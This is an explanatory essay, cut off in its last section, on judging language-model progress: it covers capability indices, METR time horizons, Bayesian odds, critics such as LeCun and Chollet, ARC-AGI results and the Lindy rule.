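# Judging the long-run prospects of machine learning techniques from short histories of rapid progress

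## What is being judged, and how short is the record?

In machine learning, programs get their abilities from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. The best-known products are large language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's GPT-2, the model that drew the most attention in 2019, was notable mainly for producing readable prose. Seven years later, its successors do work that takes a skilled person hours, and new ones are released every few weeks.

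Some people conclude from this history that the technique behind the models is not a dead end, and some also expect the progress to continue for years. Others reply that the history is too short to support either claim. Much of this disagreement comes from people judging different things, measuring progress in different ways, and meaning different things by "dead end".

### A model, a technique, a tradition

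The smallest thing anyone can judge is a single model, such as GPT-4, which is a fixed set of numbers (its parameters) that OpenAI trained and then released on a particular day.

A technique is a way of building or studying learning systems that people can improve over many versions. Two techniques account for most of the language-model record. In next-token pretraining, a network goes through a very large body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a pretrained model writes out long attempts at problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to answers that passed a check.

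A research tradition is broader still. The tradition considered here is neural networks, which rests on the long-standing hypothesis that simple connected units can learn from experience what researchers using other approaches tried to write down by hand.

A verdict at one level doesn't necessarily hold at another. A model can be obsolete in two months while its technique remains successful. This is the usual case, since the replacement mostly comes from the same technique. A technique can also fall out of use while the broader tradition continues to do well. The levels differ greatly in age too. Neural networks go back to the 1940s, OpenAI's first text-predicting transformer to 2018, and reasoning models to September 2024. So two people may both have their dates right even if one says the record is eighty years long and the other says two.

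### The record so far

- **2017:** Researchers at Google publish the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI went on to build its GPT series.
- **2019:** OpenAI releases GPT-2.
- **May 2020:** OpenAI announces GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **September 2024:** OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.
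- **October and November 2026:** Meta releases Muse Wonder (October 12), Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 (November 9), Google Gemini 4 Carbon (November 10) and OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra (November 17).

The ranking of the 2026 models depends on who does the measuring. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the leaderboard dropped nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in. Anthropic also has favourable numbers, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* reports while cautioning that they are the company's own. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s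 Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic runs. In The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026), Meta's AI chief calls Muse Wonder "competitive with the best models out there" and claims that it leads the field in agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks on a user's behalf. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technology blog post, lists another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, for November 18.

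### Two yardsticks

Progress is hard to measure over several years because the tests stop being useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) stays useful for one to three years. After that, the best models all score near the top, so the benchmark no longer shows which is better.

Epoch's remedy is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve that relates a model's score to a single underlying number for the model's general capability. It estimates all the capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, from which models did well on which benchmarks. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative benchmark in common, but models in between share benchmarks with both, so the two can still be compared.

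The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and the scale has no maximum. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. In theory, the gap between 145 and 155 is as big an advance as the gap between 100 and 110. A highly specialised model can score low on the index and still be excellent at its speciality.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measured AI systems in units of human working time. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the procedure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR has 228 tasks, nearly all to do with software, from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically with about four attempts per task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks without a valid timing, it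 uses an expert's estimate. The AI system then tries each task, usually several times, and METR fits a curve for how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The **time horizon** is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

In METR's original version the curve has the form

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and α and β are two numbers fitted separately for each AI system. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). Take an invented system with α = 4 and β = 1, and t in minutes. Its horizon is 2⁴ = 16 minutes. On tasks of 8 minutes it succeeds about 73% of the time, and on tasks of 32 minutes about 27%. So a system with a 16-minute horizon still fails plenty of shorter tasks and manages some longer ones.

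The horizon is measured in the time a human takes to do the same task, though people often misread it as the time for which an AI system can keep working. METR ignores how long the system takes. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. METR first published its chart of horizons in March 2025 and added new systems until Claude Mythos in May 2026, and the points climb roughly exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian dispute how well human time tracks difficulty for an AI, and the measure does have real faults, but they don't challenge the exponential climb. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not build in the trend.

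The same progress can look linear on one measure and exponential on the other. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR horizon. At that rate, linear growth in ECI points is exponential growth in hours of human work, so people who disagree about whether AI progress is "linear" or "exponential" may be describing the same models.

### Seventeen changes at the top

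Epoch AI also uses the ECI to track how often the lead changes. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. From then through June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 changes of lead, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The longest stay after GPT-4's was o1's, at 98 days.

It is easy to read too much into that number. Epoch counts models and not companies, so one OpenAI model overtaking another counts as a change of lead. This happened often. In the table that accompanies Epoch AI's analysis of the index's trend, four OpenAI models lead one after another between December 2025 and April 2026. Epoch also counts any rise in its best estimate, however small. In that table Claude 3 Opus overtakes GPT-4 by 0.3 points, although the uncertainty range around each score is more than 6 points wide. By mid-2026 two editions of the index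 even had different leaders, with GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points in one and behind it by 0.8 in the other. Epoch thinks counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

If two evenly matched companies took turns releasing tiny improvements, the lead would change constantly while capability barely improved. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets Epoch's count partly as a sign of stronger competition, with more frequent but smaller jumps.

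The size of the rise in the top score is better evidence of progress than the number of changes. The top score rose from about 126 to about 162 in the 39 months from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. That 36-point rise is nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 and far too large to be measurement noise, so capability on these benchmarks did rise quickly. The seven-week figure mainly shows that several companies took part.

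### Exponential growth, doubling time, S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in each equal period. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, those points lie on a straight line.

The doubling time is how long one doubling takes. To find it, divide the elapsed time by the number of doublings, which is log₂ of the end value over the start value. If a time horizon went from 4 minutes to 64 minutes in 24 months, that would be a factor of 16, or four doublings, and the doubling time would be six months. (These numbers are invented; estimates for real systems differ with the period and the method.)

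An S-curve starts out looking exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, the highest level the thing can reach. The standard version is the logistic curve. Suppose the ceiling is 100 and the quantity starts at 1, so that 1 part is full and 99 are empty. On a logistic curve it is the ratio of full to empty that grows by a constant factor. If that ratio doubles each period, the curve compares with plain doubling like this:

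| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| S-curve, ceiling 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 24.4 | 39.3 | 56.4 | 72.1 | 83.8 |

The rows are hard to tell apart for the first few periods, but by period 9 one is six times the other. The S-curve gains most per period at its inflection point, as it passes 50, half its ceiling, so the raw numbers up to that point show no slowdown.

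Scores on a single benchmark must eventually level off because no model can score above 100%. The slowdown may result from this limit even if the technique is still improving. The ECI and the time horizon have no fixed maximum, which is a large part of their appeal.

### What "dead end" can mean

People use the phrase to mean three different things. The technique may have plateaued, meaning that it has stopped improving, or nearly stopped, on some measure. It may still be improving but be unable to reach a certain goal, however much anyone develops it. Or something better may simply have overtaken it.

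In the strict sense, a technique is a "dead end" if it cannot reach a given goal, so the term has no clear meaning until someone names the goal. Text prediction could be a dead end for controlling a robot's hand but work well for drafting contracts. Arguments about whether language models are a dead end "for AI" tend to stay unresolved because one side may have in mind a useful coding assistant and the other a machine that can do any job a person can.

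These misfortunes can also occur separately. A system that reads postcodes may plateau at 99.9% accuracy and still have succeeded, if the goal was to sort the mail. Language models without reasoning training were overtaken without reaching a plateau. They kept improving after September 2024, and over the whole run from GPT-4 they gained about 6 ECI points a year, while the overall frontier, now led by reasoning models, gained 14 a year. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the best non-reasoning model up to that time at about 138 points, but it was 5 points behind o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier.

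People disagree about whether reinforcement learning for reasoning is a new technique or an improvement to an older one. If it is new, it has replaced the older technique, and the leading technique is barely two years old. Otherwise, the older technique has improved and still leads, so the record is longer.

### Two opposite errors

People can write off any young technique too early or extrapolate its early progress too far, and with GPT-3 they were tempted to do both.

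In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen writes that he was among the many people who had expected diminishing returns from making language models much bigger. Several large models released before GPT-3 had led him to suspect that returns were starting to diminish, and he had thought it might be hard to justify going beyond about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the trend continued with no noticeable change. It could also pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which surprised him more than the trend did. The pessimists had some evidence from real models, but it misled them.

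The essay also quotes a joke by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that extending GPT-3's progress far enough gives 4.398 trillion parameters as the answer to life, the universe and everything. The joke works because it is so easy to extend a line without checking whether it leads to the thing one wants. The models' error at predicting text had followed a clean curve up to GPT-3, but Branwen, for all his enthusiasm about scale, had no way to predict how much practical ability each further drop in that error would bring.

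## Does a quick succession of better models show that a technique is not a dead end?

GPT-3 was one of many models that did something critics had doubted a language model could do. Optimists now treat the whole run of such cases as an argument. They rarely spell it out, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Critics named things that language models could not do, and gave reasons to think they never would.
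2. Later models did many of these things, often within months.
3. So the critics' reasons did not identify permanent limits.
4. The limits that critics name today rest on similar reasons.
5. So today's limits are weak evidence of a permanent ceiling.

A quick succession of better models is fairly convincing evidence that a technique's present limits are a poor guide to its permanent ones. Some people also conclude that the technique is not a dead end, but that doesn't follow, because a technique can pass every limit anyone has named so far and still be unable to reach the goal somebody has in mind.

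The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, can describe the history first-hand, because he was one of the critics. Between about 2018 and 2021 he thought language models were fun toys with no practical use, and he went on thinking so after GPT-2, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Around 2021 it seemed obvious to him that next-token prediction would never produce answers that stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He was also fairly certain that it would not lead a model to build any internal picture of the world. He now says he was wrong. In March 2025 he listed four limits that a critic might still believe in:

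- **Language models can't learn from a handful of examples.** Carlini thought this was already partly wrong, because OpenAI's o3 had solved puzzles from fewer than four examples each, though at great expense.
- **They can't outdo their training data.** Researchers had trained language models on the games of weak chess players, and the models played better than anyone in the data. (One plausible reason is that weak players make different mistakes, so a model that learns their most common move filters many of the mistakes out.)
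- **They can only reason a fixed number of steps ahead.** A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but it gets another round with every token it writes, so writing out its reasoning gives it more steps.
- **They can't produce new knowledge.** Carlini left this one standing. He also found it hard to state precisely, since most new things are old ideas that someone has applied to a different problem.

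The argument has a selection problem. People remember the limits that were overcome, because those make good stories, and hardly anyone keeps a list of the limits that remain. Before the language-model era, some predictions that progress would stall proved right and others proved wrong. Step 4 is also weaker than it looks. Many of the limits overcome so far involved text, code and puzzles, where a program can often check the answer. Several that remain involve the physical world, and success at the first kind of task may not carry over.

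### What five improvements are worth

How far should five better models in a row change anyone's mind? That depends on what the alternative is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new model generation clearly improves on the last with probability 0.95 if the technique's ceiling is far away and 0.5 if it is near. Each improvement is then 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 times as likely if the ceiling is far away. If the generations are independent, five improvements multiply the odds that the ceiling is far away by 1.9⁵, or about 25. Someone who began at even odds should now think a far ceiling about 25 times as likely as a near one.

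Real generations of models aren't independent. They run on the same new data centres, and a training method that works at one company soon spreads to others. If shared causes make the five improvements worth only two independent trials, the factor is 1.9² ≈ 3.6, which is weak evidence. Rapid progress makes this problem worse, because models released weeks apart share more causes than models released years apart. Treating Epoch's 17 changes of lead as independent trials would give 1.9¹⁷, or roughly 55,000 to 1, which is not credible.

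Companies also choose what to release. Suppose a developer can make three attempts at each generation and publishes only a success. Even near the ceiling, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so the public will usually see an improvement. The factor per generation drops to about 1.14, and five generations together give less than 2 to 1. Carlini speculated about a case of this kind. Anthropic had said it would probably release Claude 3.5 Opus in late 2024, the model hadn't appeared by March 2025, and he wondered whether it was just not that impressive. (He was about to join Anthropic, but had no inside information.)

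A public failure is much stronger evidence than a success. A generation that does not clearly improve has probability 0.05 if the ceiling is far and 0.5 if it is near, so it multiplies the odds that the ceiling is near by ten and cancels more than three improvements. But people can disagree about what counts as a failure. Carlini thought GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on essentially every benchmark, while Epoch's index puts it about 12 points higher.

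The bigger problem is that "near" and "far" are not the only possibilities. The technique might keep improving for a long time and still be unable to reach the goal. On that hypothesis, too, each generation improves with probability 0.95, so the factor between "it will reach the goal" and "it will improve but fall short" is exactly 1, however many models come out. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the probabilities change like this:

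| Hypothesis | At the start | After 5 improvements | After 20 improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps improving and can reach the goal | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Keeps improving but cannot reach the goal | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Ceiling is near | 33% | 2% | about 0% |

The improvements raise the chance of reaching the goal from 33% to 49% by nearly eliminating one way of failing. The chance can never exceed 50%, a cap set entirely by the starting assumptions. For someone who began by thinking "falls short" three times as likely as "reaches the goal", the cap would be 25%. So two people who disagree about those two hypotheses before the first model will disagree just as much after the twentieth, without either making a mistake.

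### The first-step fallacy

The idea that a technique could keep improving and still fall short of its goal is an old one in AI. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought the field's optimists were committing a "first-step fallacy", taking early success as proof that the same path leads to the final goal. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be making progress towards the moon.

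The word "step" can mislead because it implies a path with the goal at the end. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in 2021 that people call success at a narrow task a first step towards general intelligence because they assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. If that assumption is wrong, a program can get steadily better at the narrow task without getting any closer to general intelligence.

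Bergstrom and West apply the idea to the present boom in *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson from their online course on language models. They object to the familiar claim that the models can't do mathematics or write good scientific papers yet, but will only get better. Their objection is plainly correct against the belief that further progress is inevitable. It has less force against someone who merely thinks further progress is likely, since that person can accept the table above and argue about the starting odds.

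To their credit, Bergstrom and West also name specific limits that other people can check. One is model collapse. When a model trains on the output of an earlier model, rare things tend to drop out of the data. After several rounds the output becomes uniform and blurry, like a photocopy of a photocopy. They expected this to cause serious problems soon, as machine-written text filled the web.

The effect is real, but it depends on the new model learning from the old model's output without much selection. Carlini describes a different method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to make its r1 model. DeepSeek gave an existing model hard problems, then strengthened whatever had led to right answers and weakened whatever had led to wrong ones. Checking the answers adds information that the model's raw output lacks, so a model can improve by learning from its own attempts. This doesn't resolve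 the worry about web text, but it means that running short of human writing need not stop progress in subjects where someone can check the answers.

### Telling a tree from a rocket

One weakness of the first-step objection is that it applies equally well to techniques that go on to succeed. Carlini illustrates the critics' view with three ways of trying to get to the moon. Builders can keep making a tower taller, and a hot-air balloon goes much higher than any tower, but only a rocket can get there. Yet someone who watched the first small rockets could have made the same objection to them. Altitude records wouldn't have shown that rockets were more promising, because in the 1930s balloons still flew far higher.

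People can tell the balloon from the rocket because they know how each one works. A balloon rises only while it is lighter than the air around it, and most of the way to the moon has no air. A rocket moves by throwing its exhaust backwards, which works just as well in a vacuum. Carlini replies to the critics that nobody has a physical law of this kind for language models. He says the critics instead name limits they expect the models never to pass, and name a new limit whenever a model passes one.

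He expects something fundamental to get in the way of exponential growth, but admits that he has no idea what, and he isn't sure who has the burden of proof. This seems about right. The lack of a known law that would stop progress doesn't help optimists much, because they would also need to explain why progress would continue, just as rocket engineers could explain why a rocket would work in space before they had sent one there.

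The closest thing optimists have to a rocket engineer's theory is the mechanism Branwen suggests in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A small network can memorise a few sums more easily than it can work out how to add, but it can't memorise all the sums in a very large body of text. With enough examples, a procedure for addition becomes the simplest way to predict the answers, and training ends up favouring it. Branwen thinks the same happens with more general skills, including learning new tasks. If he is right, better prediction leads to real understanding of whatever produced the text. The explanation is reasonable, though Branwen calls the underlying questions deep and heavily debated. It is still much weaker than the engineer's theory, because Branwen can't say which skill will appear at which network size.

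In January 1968 the AI pioneer Seymour Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, had already asked critics to be more exact. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Stuart's brother, later took up Bar-Hillel's argument, but at that time he was claiming that AI had limits in principle, that it was stagnating, and that programs could not go far beyond what they already did. Papert replied that computers, like people, have some obvious limits, such as being unable to draw a round square, and that a more significant limit has no bearing on research until someone says where it is. He also accused Dreyfus of treating difficulties that researchers had reported for particular programs as obstacles for all possible programs. On stagnation, he asked how Dreyfus measured progress and how much of it would refute him. Dreyfus had not even asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million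 times the capacity might do better.

Papert's questions are good ones to ask any critic, but he was defending what computers in general might do, not the prospects of a particular technique. One program's failure at chess doesn't show that chess is impossible for computers, and computers could one day play superb chess without the programs of 1968 having been on the way there. Most current critics of language models believe that human-level AI is possible but think that language models are the wrong way to get it.

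### What would count against the critics?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has stated the goal most clearly. He means intelligence like a person's, including the ability to act in the physical world. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he left Meta to build "world models" at his start-up, AMI, and explained at a conference in July 2026 why he thinks large language models are a dead end. (A world model, roughly, is a system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change.)

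CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* describes a calculation that LeCun uses. A typical large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At about 3 bytes per token, that is about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received about as much raw data just from looking around. LeCun concludes that more text won't produce human-level intelligence.

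The arithmetic is correct, but bytes are a crude measure. What a child sees changes little from one second to the next, while a few bytes of text can convey a lot. LeCun's better argument is that writing records only a small, abstract part of what people know. That argument applies to learning from text alone, and developers now also train their models on images and the results of actions.

On November 22, 2026, LeCun replied to Elon Musk, who had taken a new mathematical proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived (NDTV, 2026). LeCun pointed out that level-5 autonomous driving (a car that can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions) still does not exist. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the companies have billions of hours of data, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. "That's a rather strange kind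 of superintelligence," he added. Some users objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

The objection about the 17 years is fair, though LeCun could reply that a person spends those years building a world model, which is his point. His examples are good evidence against Musk's claim but weaker evidence about language models, because most of the trouble car companies have had with driving has not involved text predictors. The examples do suggest a test that could show he is wrong. If a system built on a language model could drive anywhere after 20 hours of practice, LeCun would have been wrong about something important, unless the system owed its success to a separate world model that its makers had trained on video, in which case he would have been right.

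Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people write, when they should be learning from the results of their own actions. He wants systems that have goals and keep learning while they work. Optimists often cite his 2019 essay on the power of general methods and more computing, but Sutton thinks language models rely too heavily on human knowledge. Developers have since moved partway towards his view by using reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for results. This makes his criticism harder to test, because he could count the success of these models as support for his own approach. A clearer test would be whether a model that stops learning when its training ends can handle a job that changes over years as well as a person who learns while doing it.

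The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has campaigned for nearly a decade for symbolic world models, in which a program represents its surroundings with explicit symbols and rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called OpenAI's September model a genuine advance and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the system builds and manipulates such models. His position is hard to test because he took the model's success as a sign that symbols work, but would also have taken its failure as a sign that symbols were missing. Both reactions can be reasonable, but only if he didn't also hold that people would have to build the symbols in. That stronger claim is doubtful if the system developed them through ordinary training. Marcus complains, with reason, that OpenAI has told outsiders little about how the system works.

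Marcus does ask how robust the ability is, which results could settle. He expects plenty of problems on open-ended real-world tasks and the best performance where a program can verify answers. Reliable performance on tasks that nobody can easily check would count against his view. By November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he was arguing mainly about money and reliability, and he conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. The financial argument is a separate criticism, because a technique can lose its investors money and still reach a technical goal.

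Optimists should also have to say what evidence would change their minds. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen complained that AI researchers learn nothing from their falsified predictions. He thought they should ask whether there is any way GPT-3 might work, rather than search like a lawyer for some way it might not. Almost any young technique could meet that standard. But he also says it would be bad news if gains effectively halted or began to need far more computing than anyone could afford. Carlini, who argues for wide error bars and belongs to neither camp, said he would become much more sceptical of explosive progress if nobody showed within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one. He thought DeepSeek had almost done it already.

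### Can a language model find something new?

The proof that excited Musk is relevant to the one limit on language models that Carlini did not reject in 2025, that they can't produce new knowledge. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he said he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes how prime numbers are distributed. Many people have announced proofs of it, so this one needed checking before anyone drew conclusions from it.

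Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it one day later. A Lean proof can go wrong by proving something slightly different from the intended statement, so volunteers used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, which experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several independent checking programs then confirmed the proof, and two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

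So the theorem is about as secure as a theorem can be, but the certificate doesn't show who found what. The only source for that is Alpöge's own account, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier setting. The method depends on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced that tool with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. He also claims a more general theorem, which the community's certificate does not cover.

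International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no human yet fully understands the argument and that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. The prize rules predate this kind of AI, so the delay is not a sign that the institute doubts the proof.

If Alpöge's account is even roughly accurate, language models can do more than repeat what people already know. He works for Anthropic and so has an interest in the matter, but he plays down his own part, which people who prove a famous theorem don't usually do. A strong mathematician picked the approach, so the result doesn't show that Claude could have found the proof alone. The result is also in mathematics, the subject where checking is easiest, and Marcus expected the models to do best there. LeCun can accept all of this, because his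 claim was about human-like intelligence and he posted his examples two days after the proof came out.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Unlike the others, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, built a test for his case. He cares about how efficiently a system picks up a new skill, rather than how many skills it already has. He thinks the industry has put too much into large language models. His best-known complaint, which Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeats in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, is that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of what people can do.

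In 2019 he published the first ARC-AGI test. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and an unstated rule, such as "let the objects fall", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The system must apply that rule to a new grid. The rule changes from task to task, so memorised answers shouldn't help much. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the same test. ARC-AGI-3 uses games, and Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the system gets no instructions. It has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan.

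| Test | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020): 0%; GPT-4o (2024): 5% | o3 (December 2024): 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing; Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026): 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Best models at release: under 5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026): 77% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Best model at release: about 0.5% | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026): 30%; GPT-6 Astra (September 2026): 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |

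In almost every row, optimists can find a quick succession of better models to cite as evidence that the technique is not a dead end. Models took about five years to beat the first test, less than one year to beat the second, and about six months to beat the third.

But the first row also contains the best example of what that argument misses. In the four years between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, language models got much better at nearly everything, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% to 5%. Scores rose sharply when OpenAI added reinforcement learning for reasoning. Chollet was roughly right about the old technique if that addition counts as a new one, but wrong if it counts as an improvement to the old one. He welcomed o3 as a real breakthrough.

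A model can also score high on one of these tests without having general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer that the company designed around the grids and trained only on ARC data. It has 75 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3. After a little over four hours on a single chip, it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, with two tries at each. The company reported this result itself and used public tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the official scores. Bergstrom and West advise people to look for a narrow model that does the job better. This narrow model needs very little computation for ARC-AGI-1, but it gets only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

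GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the program that passes each screen of the game to the model, returns the model's moves to the game, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000 with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

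Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol was tested with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness. That is still a large jump, but the harness also matters a lot. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

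Comparisons between two models should use the Standard harness for both. The 99.9% result can still help answer whether systems of this kind can learn unfamiliar games at all, because the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, gives Astra back its own earlier thinking and no hints about the games. A person who forgot most of their reasoning after each move would also do badly, and few people would blame this on a lack of intelligence. The Next Web's headline therefore goes a little too far.

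Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called this effectively human parity on the benchmark. ARC Prize also found that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

These scores refute the claim that systems built on language models can't work out new rules from a little experience. They also count against Bergstrom and West's view that language models would find rare situations difficult or impossible because they have no underlying logical model to fall back on. Astra seems to have built such a model when the games required it. However, Bergstrom and West's example was a self-driving car that meets an overturned truck, and far fewer unexpected things can happen in a game with a fixed screen and a small set of moves than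 on a road. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports the same reservation from ARC Prize itself, which says that the games are closed environments and that a perfect score is not proof of AGI.

Recent results on the ARC-AGI tests also give a reason not to expect too much from the next perfect score. In early 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had 98% on ARC-AGI-1, which tests how well a system copes with the unfamiliar. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, the same model scored 0.4% on it, while people could solve all of the games. Astra had caught up six months later, which supports the optimists, but nobody could have predicted either result from the 98%. Chollet has said that AGI will be here when people can no longer think up tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. Driving anywhere after 20 hours of practice would be a good candidate for the next such task, and it is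 much harder to fit into a closed game.

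## Does the age of a trend predict how long it will last?

Some people estimate how much longer models will keep improving using only the number of years they have been improving already. This method is easy to use because it requires no knowledge of chips, money or how language models work, but leaving those out is also its main flaw.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of the method in 1969, while he was looking at the Berlin Wall. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) quotes his account. Gott was touring Europe, so the date of his visit had nothing to do with the wall's history. He reasoned that he was equally likely to be seeing the wall at any point in its life, and so had a 50% chance of being in the middle half. At the start of that half, a quarter of the wall's life would be over, and its future would be three times as long as its past. At the end, its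 future would be a third as long as its past. The wall was eight years old, so Gott told a friend that it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

Gott published the argument in *Nature* in 1993 as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. The Copernican principle is the idea that observers shouldn't assume they occupy a special place in the universe. Gott extended it to time and used it to estimate that the human species will last between 200,000 and 8 million years in total.

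### Deriving the rule

Let t be the age of a trend, T its unknown total lifespan, and s some number of further years. The fraction of the trend's life that has passed is t/T. Gott assumes that this fraction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The trend ends within s more years if T is at most t + s, which is the same as t/T being at least t/(t + s). The chance of that is

1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

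If s equals t, the chance is one half. The median prediction is therefore that a trend will continue for as long as it has already lasted. This is Lindy's law, named after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long each other's shows would run. Under this rule, the older a trend is, the less likely it is to end within the next year. A one-year-old trend has a 50% chance of ending within a year, and a seven-year-old trend has a 12.5% chance.

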